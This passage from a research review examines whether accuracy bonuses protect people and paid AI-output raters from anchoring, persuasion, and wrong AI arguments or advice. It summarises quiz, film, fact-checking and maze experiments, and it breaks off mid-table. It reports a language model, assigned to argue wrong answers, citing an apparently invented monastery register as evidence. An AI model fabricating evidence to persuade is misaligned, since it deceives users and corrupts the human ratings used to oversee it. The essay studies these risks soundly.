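Anchoring research tests the effort-and-skill account more directly. For years, most studies found that people paid for accuracy stayed as close to an anchor as unpaid people did. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, ran two experiments, one on financial incentives and one on warnings. They concluded that pay makes people move further from anchors they think of themselves, but not from anchors an experimenter gives them. Someone estimating when George Washington became president, for example, may think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward from there.

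Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered a different explanation. A person who starts from 1776 knows that the answer is later, but a person asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles may not know which way to adjust. If she guesses 1,500 and then learns that she will be paid for accuracy, she may worry that she has already moved too far from 1,200.

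The researchers first checked that people have this worry. They asked students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, starting from 1,200 miles. When students did not know whether the answer was above or below 1,200, only 27% thought they had moved too little from it. When the researchers told them which it was, 51% thought so.

The main experiment randomly varied both pay and information among 249 students, who estimated ten quantities after seeing an anchor. Half could win $100 for the most accurate estimates overall, and half knew whether each answer lay above or below the anchor. The prize reduced the effect of the anchor on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but had no such effect among those who did not. As the effort-and-skill account predicts, pay helped only when students knew how to use their effort.

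In some of the other experiments, pay moved people back towards the anchor. Simmons and colleagues asked participants for an estimate, then offered a prize for accuracy and let them revise the estimate. The changes below are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means a move away from the anchor.

| Prize | Anchor | Direction obvious | Direction unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $50 gift certificate | supplied by the researchers | +0.26 | −0.07 |
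| Chance of a $100 gift card | thought of by the participant | +0.24 | −0.21 |

In the second of these experiments, participants used normal human body temperature as their own starting point. When a prize was at stake, those who estimated the highest temperature ever recorded in a person moved further from that starting point, while those who estimated the temperature of a bobcat moved closer to it. In another experiment, participants earned $1 for each answer close to the truth, and the pattern was the same, but there were only 57 participants and the results were borderline.

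Moving back towards an anchor is sometimes right, because a person may have adjusted too far from it. But the direction in which people moved depended on what they knew, and in two of the experiments the added motivation seems to have strengthened the influence of an anchor that participants could not confidently reject.

Warnings may be less dependable than the original studies suggested. According to Norris (2019), Epley and Gilovich found that a warning made people move further from an anchor only when they had generated it themselves. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated the work in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* and did not find that a warning changed the anchoring effect. Their replications do not bear on the results on money.

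### Why people who care more can be easier to persuade

An anchor is only a number, while a persuasive answer gives reasons. Persuasion researchers have long distinguished the reasons in a message from cues, such as the author's reputation, that a reader can use without following the argument.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had students listen to a proposal to require undergraduates to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject to graduate. Some students learned that the rule might begin the following year and would affect them, while others learned that it might begin in ten years. The proposal came either from a high-school class or from a commission headed by a Princeton professor, and its arguments were either strong or weak.

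Students who might have to take the examination responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those the rule would not affect responded mainly to the source. Caring about the issue made students harder to persuade with weak arguments and easier to persuade with strong ones.

The researchers classed an argument as strong if it had led students in an earlier test to think mostly favourable thoughts. A false argument can be strong by this definition if readers do not notice what is wrong with it. A language model may produce such an argument when it writes fluent, detailed reasons for a wrong answer.

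*Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) examined arguments whose quality was hard to judge. Participants read a description of a new telephone answering machine that appeared to come either from *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or from a sales pamphlet for the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous. Some participants believed their opinions would count heavily in the decision whether to sell the machine, while others believed their opinions would make little difference.

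When the task seemed unimportant, participants relied on the source. When it seemed important and the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak, they relied on the arguments. But when it seemed important and the arguments were ambiguous, the source still influenced them. They thought carefully about the description, but the source's reputation affected those thoughts, so the same ambiguous points seemed more favourable when they came from *Consumer Reports*.

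Neither experiment paid people for correct answers, and neither question had a correct answer. *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) came closer to paying for accuracy. Participants saw a picture of a "perpetrator" and then tried to pick him out of a line-up. On some trials, two people working for the researchers first gave the same wrong answer. Participants had plenty of time to look at the pictures in the easy version, but saw them only briefly in the hard version. To make the task important, the researchers told some participants that police and courts would use the test, and offered $20 for the best performance.

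| Version | Followed the wrong answer, low importance | Followed the wrong answer, high importance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 16% |
| Hard | 35% | 51% |

Making the task seem more important cut conformity by half on the easy version and raised it by nearly half on the hard one. The conformity percentages include some participants who would have picked the wrong face without hearing anyone else, especially on the hard version, so they are not exact measures of persuasion. The researchers also combined the money with a story about police and courts, so the money alone may not have caused the change. The reversal still makes sense, because when accuracy matters, people have good reason to trust their own eyes if they saw the face clearly, and to trust two people who agree if they barely saw it.

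### What this predicts for a paid rater

The simplest prediction is that pay should reduce the influence of superficial cues but may make a false argument more persuasive when the rater cannot see its flaw. The conformity experiment and the experiment on ambiguous arguments complicate the prediction about cues, since cues kept or gained influence when people could not judge the matter for themselves. In the table, a cue means something like a confident tone, great length or a claim of expertise.

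| What misleads the rater | Flaw she can detect | Flaw she cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| A cue | Pay weakens the effect. She reads the content and finds the error. | Pay may do nothing, or may make her rely more on the cue because she has little else to go on. |
| A false argument | Pay weakens the effect. She follows the steps and finds the one that fails. | Pay may strengthen the effect. She takes in more of an argument that seems sound. |

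In practice, a flaw is rarely visible to every rater or to none, so what matters is how many careful readers would find it. Suppose 40% of people who skim a false argument accept its conclusion. Careful readers who miss the flaw take in more of the reasons, and 60% of them accept it. If a share *q* of careful readers finds the flaw and rejects the conclusion, then the share of careful readers who accept it is

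(1 − *q*) × 60%

This exceeds 40% whenever *q* is below one third. With these invented figures, a bonus that turns skimmers into careful readers reduces persuasion if more than a third of careful readers can find the flaw, and increases it if fewer can. The threshold would be lower if careful reading added less to the argument's appeal. If it added nothing, a bonus could never increase persuasion in this way.

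The false-argument half of the table is partly an inference, because nobody in these experiments earned money for spotting a flaw in a false but convincing argument. The result on strong arguments comes from students who cared about an exam, and a few cents for a correct rating may not have the same effect as the prospect of an exam. For text from language models, *q* may be low, since participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues rarely noticed the AI's inaccurate claims, though they earned nothing for checking. Experiments that combine accuracy pay with AI arguments or advice test this more directly.

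### Having to justify a judgment

Employers can also ask people to explain their judgments, which psychologists call accountability. In a review of the research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that asking for explanations improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they do not know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares how people reached it and has a legitimate reason to ask.

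People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, which saves them the trouble of working out their own. A rater who knows that her supervisor likes long, confident answers can satisfy him by choosing them. But people who learn only after making a decision that they must justify it tend to look for reasons why they were right. Telling a rater to explain her choice only after she has made it may therefore help her defend the choice without improving it.

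Accountability, like pay, increases effort without adding skill. Lerner and Tetlock found that it can reduce errors that come from giving too little attention to the available evidence, but does little for errors that people could avoid only with special training, such as in statistics. It can even make some errors worse. In experiments on prediction, people who had to justify their answers gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use everything they had read. A long AI answer full of true but irrelevant facts could mislead a conscientious rater in the same way.

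## People paid to be right who hear AI arguments or advice

The experiments on anchors and line-ups suggest that paying for accuracy helps people who can judge a matter for themselves but may not help those who cannot. An AI that argues for a wrong answer could leave people unable to judge for themselves, because it can give plausible reasons they cannot check. Researchers have run experiments in which people could earn money for correct answers while an AI argued with them or advised them.

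### A quiz with prizes for the best scores

Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a ten-question quiz to 888 people in the United States. Each earned £5 for taking part, and the most accurate won another £10. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and 354 chatted with a human participant who could win £10 for being persuasive.

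Every question had two answers, and the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. The rules forbade web searches and AI tools.

Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. Others offered a choice between a real answer and an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or "The Ballet of the Swan". The rest were forecasts, such as whether a stock index would be higher in two weeks.

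| Quiz takers | Correct answers (%) | Difference from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2 | – |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4 | +12.2 |
| A human argued for the right answer | 78.0 | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1 | −15.1 |
| A human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4 | −7.8 |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers therefore got about a fifth fewer questions right than they would have alone. Averaged over arguments for right and wrong answers, people who talked to Claude got about 69% right, about the same as people who talked to nobody, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

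Including the forecasts probably understates the harm from misleading arguments. Nobody knew the outcomes on the day of the quiz, so the researchers used the previous two weeks' trend in place of a correct answer. The trend pointed the right way for only 14 of the 18 forecasts, so persuaders assigned to mislead sometimes argued for what turned out to be true. Without the forecasts, Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by about 19 points and those of human persuaders by about 9.

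Wrong arguments can lead people to give up correct answers, even on questions that most people get right on their own. When Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the harm to accuracy from Claude's wrong arguments fell to 10.9 points. The harm must therefore have been above average on those easy questions, although people also had more accuracy to lose on them.

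Asking for evidence did not necessarily help either. One quiz taker asked which documents showed that "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the Reformation. Claude cited an apparently invented register from a monastery in Erfurt that listed him as "Brother Luther". Unlike a rater with web access, these quiz takers could not look for the register.

About 91% of the people who talked to Claude correctly guessed that it was an AI, so the effect did not depend on mistaking it for a person. The people who talked to Claude also reported more confidence in their answers than people who worked alone (78.9 versus 66.5 out of 100).

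Claude's tone may explain part of its advantage over human persuaders. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, and this statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead of nearly 8 points in how often quiz takers chose its side. Nobody varied the wording experimentally, so these words may only reflect some other feature of Claude's writing. If they matter, a confident tone helped persuade people even when they had a prize to win.

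A follow-up with 559 new participants used the language model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Participants' accuracy was 75.3% on their own, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. That 17.5-point drop was slightly larger than the one Claude caused. Both models date from 2024, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that successive generations of models have become more persuasive, so current ones might have larger effects.

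### Growing resistance over ten questions

Quiz takers followed the AI models less as the quiz went on. The compliance rate is the share of answers that matched the side the persuader argued for. On the first question, Claude's rate was about 13 percentage points higher than human persuaders' rate. Claude's rate then fell by about one point per question and DeepSeek's by 0.8 points, while human persuaders' rate did not change.

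Liu and colleagues describe no feedback between questions and report revealing the correct answers in a debriefing at the end. Quiz takers who became suspicious were therefore not responding to feedback and had to rely on what they already knew.

The pattern of the decline fits that explanation. When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. When it argued for right answers, the decline was 0.5 points per question and could have been chance. Compliance was also lower after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against (60.5%, compared with 72.6% before). But people who know more have this experience more often, and may have been less inclined to follow Claude from the start. Another possible cause of the decline is that both models repeated phrases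 more than human persuaders did, which may have made their tactics easier to notice.

A decline of 14 points is nearly as large as the average harm, so it would matter if raters developed the same resistance. They have less opportunity to do so than the quiz takers, who each dealt with a single partner that argued for the wrong answer half the time. A rater may read answers from several unnamed models, and can learn that one is unreliable only by recognising its errors.

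### No comparison group on a flat fee

Every quiz taker could win a prize for accuracy, including those who worked alone. Because no group was paid a flat fee, the experiment can't show what share of the persuasion effect remains when people are paid for accuracy. Claude's effect was 15.1 points. If the effect under a flat fee were 15 points, about all of it would remain, and if it were 30, about half would. The experiment shows that people can still be persuaded when they are paid for accuracy, but not whether the pay changed the effect.

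The pay was also a weak incentive. The 708 quiz takers with a persuader competed for 50 prizes, worth an average of 71 pence per person, or 7 pence a question. An extra correct answer earned nothing unless it moved someone into the top 7%. Solo quiz takers had better odds, with 25 prizes for 180 people. If they knew this and tried harder as a result, the measured harm is slightly too large.

### Wrong advice about films

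Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the pay in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Their five experiments, published in July 2026, had 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash usually got wrong. For example, one character's pet was a cat, but the model named a capuchin monkey, a falcon and a dove in separate replies.

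Participants could always decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. Access to the AI cut the share of declined questions from 36% to 6% in one experiment and from 44% to 3% in the other.

Studies 2, 3 and 4 added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they declined to answer. In Studies 2 and 3, people chose whether to see the AI's advice. In Study 4, it appeared automatically beside every question. The table shows percentages of all answers, and the percentage of wrong answers was calculated by subtraction.

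| Study and condition | Correct, flat fee | Correct, with stakes | Declined, flat fee | Declined, with stakes | Wrong, flat fee | Wrong, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no AI | 27.6 | 33.4 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 55.1 | 45.5 |
| 2, AI on request | 10.0 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 88.6 | 80.9 |
| 3, no AI | 27.8 | 26.9 | 31.7 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 32.4 |
| 3, AI on request | 10.5 | 16.0 | 1.7 | 7.8 | 87.8 | 76.2 |
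| 4, no AI | 27.1 | 27.1 | 34.5 | 39.3 | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| 4, AI always shown | 7.2 | 14.3 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 91.6 | 78.6 |

In Study 2, the stakes raised the share of correct answers both with the AI and without it. In Studies 3 and 4, they raised it only among people who had the AI. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse for Study 4, but the results table leaves no doubt.)

The stakes had a less consistent effect on how often people declined to answer. They made no significant difference in Study 2. In Study 3, people declined more often when money was at stake, both with and without the AI. In Study 4, the increase was significant only with the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of that in any of the three studies. Even with money at stake, people who had the AI declined at most 8% of the questions.

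Because pay varied, these studies yield a remaining share, here for the effect of wrong advice:

| Study | Correct answers lost to AI, flat fee (points) | Correct answers lost to AI, with stakes (points) | Remaining share | Wrong answers added by AI, flat fee (points) | Wrong answers added by AI, with stakes (points) | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.6 | 16.1 | 0.91 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 1.06 |
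| 3 | 17.3 | 10.9 | 0.63 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 0.64 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 0.85 |

For correct answers, the reduction in harm from accuracy pay was statistically significant in Studies 3 and 4 but not in Study 2. In a simple average of the three studies, about 73% of the harm remained, with a margin of error from roughly 60% to 90%, so accuracy pay removed perhaps a quarter of it.

The stakes did less to reduce the AI's effect on wrong answers, and about 93% of that effect remained on average. They lowered the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 13 points among people with the AI, but also by 5 to 10 points among people without it, so the gap between the two groups barely narrowed. The wrong-answer measure matters more for training data when raters may skip a comparison, because skipping adds no error to the data.

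Part of the improvement in Studies 2 and 3 came from people avoiding the advice. When money was at stake, they asked for it on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Study 4 is the closest of the three to a rater's position, because the advice was in front of people and a rater cannot avoid the text she has to judge. In that study, wrong answers fell by 13 points when money was at stake. About 7 of those points became correct answers and 6 became refusals to answer, so some people overrode the advice they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers. Probably few did, because in Studies 3 and 4 people without the AI had the same reason to search and their accuracy did not improve.

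Following the advice cost participants money. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has a better than even chance of being right. In Study 4, the average participant who saw the advice answered often and was often wrong, losing about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for someone without it. People may have kept answering because the AI made them more confident. In Study 2, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 on a flat fee, and from 38 to 74 with stakes.

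Reminders may have made the stakes more effective. The researchers explained the payment rule once in Study 2 but repeated it with every question in Studies 3 and 4, where the stakes did more to protect correct answers. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were after each question, which may have encouraged guessing and could also explain the difference. Larger amounts might have done more, since these were small, though a bonus a hundred times as large did little for the students in Nairobi.

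### Pay combined with feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants questions that require careful thought, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The control group received neither these rewards nor the feedback.

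| Question | Correct, control group (%) | Correct, pay and feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Accurate chatbot available | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Faulty chatbot available | 30.7 | 45.5 |

People with pay and feedback rejected the faulty chatbot's advice 42% of the time when they consulted it, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice. This looks like a large gain in resistance, and accuracy rose by 15 points on questions where the chatbot was faulty.

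But pay and feedback raised accuracy even more when people answered without the chatbot. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points in the control group and 18.7 points in the group with pay and feedback, a remaining share of 1.6. This 7-point increase in harm is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot. The proportional loss was nearly the same in both groups, as the faulty chatbot reduced correct answers by 28% in the control group and 29% in the other. The experiment cannot separate the effect of pay from that of feedback.

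A plausible explanation for the contrast with the film studies is that thinking harder improves people's own answers to reasoning problems but not to questions such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. In Studies 3 and 4, higher stakes therefore didn't help people without the AI, and the only effect of extra care was to make people doubt the AI's advice. On a reasoning problem, people working alone also benefit from taking more care, so the gap need not close. Rating a mathematical proof is like the reasoning problems, while rating an obscure factual claim without looking it up is like the film questions.

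Some people also followed faulty advice more than others. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, the chatbot had more influence on people who trusted AI and less on those who scored high on reasoning tests or on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that, of the traits on its questionnaire, low need for cognition was most clearly linked to being persuaded. These are correlations, but they suggest that the choice of raters could matter, as well as how they are paid.

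### Arguing for a side and showing an answer

Step 3.5 Flash gave only one or two sentences of advice and, unlike Claude and DeepSeek, could not answer objections or adapt to the person. Yet its advice reduced correct answers by a larger proportion. In Study 4, people with stakes lost nearly half of the correct answers they would otherwise have given, compared with about a fifth for Claude's wrong arguments in the quiz.

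This does not show that advice is more powerful than argument. Quiz takers had only two options, so even someone who believed everything Claude said about one question could make up for it by guessing well on another, and many of them knew the answers. They also had an explicit warning that their partner might not be helpful. Most people had little idea what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, so they had no belief that conflicted with a fluent sentence about a Fiat 500.

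Rating a response falls somewhere between the quiz and the film studies. The response often contains an argument, as Claude's messages did, but the rater usually cannot question its author. The argument appears whether or not she wants it, as in Study 4. The quiz is the better guide to how much a persuasive argument affects people paid for accuracy. Only the film studies isolate the effect of the pay itself, and they tested advice that was not backed by an opponent's argument.

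All these participants came from the survey site Prolific, and none worked as professional raters. They also heard only one side at a time, whereas a rater who compares a right answer with a wrong one may read a case for each. The better answer could then help her see the flaw in the worse one, if she can tell which is better.

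## Bonuses for raters who check AI output

In the quiz and film studies, people answered questions while an AI argued with them or advised them. Annotators more often judge what an AI has produced. Several experiments have offered bonuses to people who check AI output, on tasks from fact-checking to solving mazes. A higher bonus made people accept fewer wrong answers in the maze experiment, but bonuses made little or no difference on the tasks that most resemble annotation.

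### Fact-checking sentences written by Gemini

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited through Prolific to check sentences that Google's language model Gemini had written in reply to real users. Raters could search the web before judging whether a sentence was accurate. To create the answer key, three raters from a separate pool with training in fact-checking judged each sentence.

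Some of the Prolific raters had help from an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted the most relevant evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. Its confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that reached the most common verdict.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help. A developer might therefore accept the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and send the other sentences to people. The bonus results cover 280 low-confidence sentences. The AI's confidence in these was 62% or lower, and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

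The researchers first compared ten groups without a bonus, each with about 72 raters. Nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one worked without help. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings in three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.4 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
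| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

(The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row.) Verdicts with reasons helped raters a great deal when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, meaning that raters did worse with the AI's wrong advice than they would have done with none. They were right less than half the time on the sentences the AI got wrong, so a majority vote among more raters would often confirm the AI's mistake. Raters who saw only the search results and the evidence showed no such loss.

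### An hour's pay for 80% accuracy

Three more groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. Among raters without help, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but its margin of error was five or six points either way, so the true gain could be as large as the 6.6 points that a bonus produced for science posts from little-known outlets.

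The bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the bonus helped with harder items, since unaided raters also did worse on these sentences than on the others. The evidence for this is thin, because the gain was barely significant (p = 0.049), it was one of many comparisons, and the overall figures imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell from 71.3% to about 70%.

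The bonus did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, its evidence, reasoning and verdict cut the odds of a correct rating by about 54% among raters without a bonus and by about 67% among raters with one. The larger loss under the bonus could easily be due to chance, but a remaining share calculated from these results would be above 1. On these sentences, the bonus seems to have helped raters who worked alone but not those who saw the AI's wrong verdict.

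This comparison is weaker because the groups worked at different times. The unaided bonus group worked at the same time as the groups without a bonus, but the two bonus groups with AI help worked a week later. No rater took part in more than one of these groups, but all came from the same pool, whose members became more accurate over time. If the later groups were already somewhat better at the task, the AI's wrong verdicts reduced accuracy under the bonus slightly more than the figures show.

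The payment rule may also have weakened the incentive, because a typical rater was unlikely to reach 80%. Suppose a rater has a 68% chance of being right on each sentence. If she rates 36 sentences, about the average in the groups without a bonus, she has roughly a 7% chance of reaching the target. If she stops after six, she needs five correct answers and has a 38% chance. The rule therefore favoured raters who stopped early over those who kept working carefully. The bonus still led raters to spend longer on each sentence, but the extra time hardly improved their ratings, as the effort-and-skill account would predict for people who lack the knowledge to settle a hard question.

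The bonus also reduced how much the AI helped. Without the bonus, raters who saw only the AI's evidence led unaided raters by six points, but with it the lead was 3.5 points and no longer significant. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) found a similar pattern in a prescribing task. Before seeing AI advice, participants on one incentive scheme were more accurate than those on a flat fee (p = 0.014), but after the advice the two groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.969). The experiment is only indirect evidence about accuracy pay, because another scheme also raised initial accuracy even though it paid for each medicine prescribed, whether or not the prescription was right.

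### Practised raters still followed the AI

Jain and colleagues later repeated the task with the same pool of raters. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult ones. The gain on the difficult sentences was much larger than the gain from the bonus.

Practice is the likely cause, but the study does not isolate its effect. The raters may also have worked on factuality tasks for other teams at the company. The study did not assign practice at random, and raters who found the work hard may have been less likely to come back.

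With these better raters, showing the AI's evidence alone no longer raised accuracy. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004), though it had not lowered accuracy overall in the earlier experiments. The same display without the confidence scores had no significant effect.

The raters' own improvement may explain the change. Their lead over the AI on these sentences had doubled, from about 7 points to about 14, so deferring to the AI lowered their accuracy more than before. If a rater adopted the AI's verdict on a random 30% of the sentences, their accuracy would fall from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice evidently taught people to check facts better, but not when to ignore the AI. A rating team that measured only unaided accuracy would have seen large progress and missed this weakness.

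### Emissions figures from company tables

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a small bonus in a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people recruited through Prolific checked greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a value for a particular year and category of emissions, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values and planted the errors, but participants believed an AI had extracted the values from the reports.

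Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value. Before the task, the researchers told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

The bonus had no meaningful effect. Participants who knew about it rejected slightly more values, including correct ones, and were no more accurate. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a bonus effect on accuracy of more than about two percentage points, because another comparison between two halves of the sample found a two-point difference (p = 0.028).

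The incentive was worth an average of only 7.5 pence a person, or about a penny for each scored table, and participants could not tell whether they were near the top 10%. Beck and colleagues list the small amount and the poor odds as possible explanations. They also suggest that people were already doing their best on a difficult task.

The errors that participants missed support the last explanation. They handled values correctly at very different rates depending on what was wrong:

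| Error in the suggested value | Handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as confused digits | 82 |
| Value from the wrong year or wrong category | about 77 |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31 |

Anyone who compares the digits on the screen can find a spelling mistake. To find an error of the last kind, a participant had to understand rules that appeared in the tutorial and again at the bottom of every screen. One table required knowledge of two methods of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted the suggested value, which was correct.

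People missed 18% of the spelling mistakes, and greater effort could have helped them catch more. But if the bonus had halved the misses on that one table out of seven, average accuracy would have risen by only 1.3 points. The null overall result therefore does not rule out that the bonus helped people catch simple errors.

The experiment measured how often people accepted wrong values from the AI, but it can't show whether they did worse with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone, because every group saw the AI's suggestions. Participants who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics, and the bonus did not predict it.

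### A bonus for good questions and a bonus for right answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge an AI's answers in fields they do not know. In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first guessed on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and gave a final answer. They could not consult other sources.

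Half the participants knew they could earn £6 on top of a fee of about £18. Telling them about this bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they moved towards the AI's answer.

This is weak evidence about accuracy pay, because the bonus did not depend on correct answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of each participant's conversation and told it to imitate the participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. Participants earned the £6 only if this raised the model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points from its usual 75%. Nobody did, although one came within a fraction of a point. Participants could get all four questions right and earn nothing, and they could not tell which ways of questioning would help an AI that imitated them.

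The second study includes a better test of pay, though the researchers did not randomise it. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain through the website Upwork, and each answered 48 questions in the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer with reasons from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong, and its answers were correct 75% of the time.

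The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 for each question they completed, whatever they answered. The other 39 earned the same rate plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. This bonus could reach $675, far more than in the other experiments on checking AI output.

Half of the freelancers in each wave also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

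| Freelancers | No bonus | $15 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 74 | 74 |
| AI's answer and research suggestions | 72 | 75 |

All four groups did about as well as someone who copied every answer from the AI. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong, including freelancers in the group that earned $15 for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, a freelancer who confirms three true statements in an argument may trust its conclusion more, even though the fourth statement is wrong.

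The two waves differed in more than the bonus. For the second wave, the researchers also rewrote the instructions, required written reasons from everyone, and stopped asking people to fill the whole 20 minutes if they had already reached a conclusion. Any of these changes could have hidden a small benefit from the bonus, but a large benefit seems unlikely because accuracy hardly changed.

The questions could be answered through online research. Ten other freelancers answered them without seeing anything from the AI and averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that seeing the AI's answers raised the weakest researchers to the AI's level of accuracy and may have kept the strongest from exceeding it.

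### Higher rewards for solving mazes

The evidence for bonuses comes from an experiment with a simpler task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people from Prolific to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time in most of the experiments. For half the participants, it also highlighted its supposed path to that exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

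In the experiment on pay, 114 people solved 50-by-50 mazes. They earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. If this is a difference in log-odds, as the scale of the study's other estimates suggests, the higher reward cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 60%.

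The result is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting the AI's wrong answer, but nobody in the experiment solved the test mazes without the AI. The 50 cents may have made people better at mazes in general, not just at rejecting wrong answers. The design also made the difference in pay obvious. Someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may stop trying when the pay falls to a cent, so part of the effect could come from reduced effort at the low rate.

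However, the difference in definitions does not explain why the bonus failed in the fact-checking study. We can count how often raters agreed with the AI's wrong verdicts in that study too, and the reported estimates imply that those who saw the full reasoning did so more than half the time, with or without the bonus.

### Why the bonus worked in the mazes

| Experiment | Reward | What earned it | How people could check the AI | Effect on errors |
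|---|---|---|---|---|
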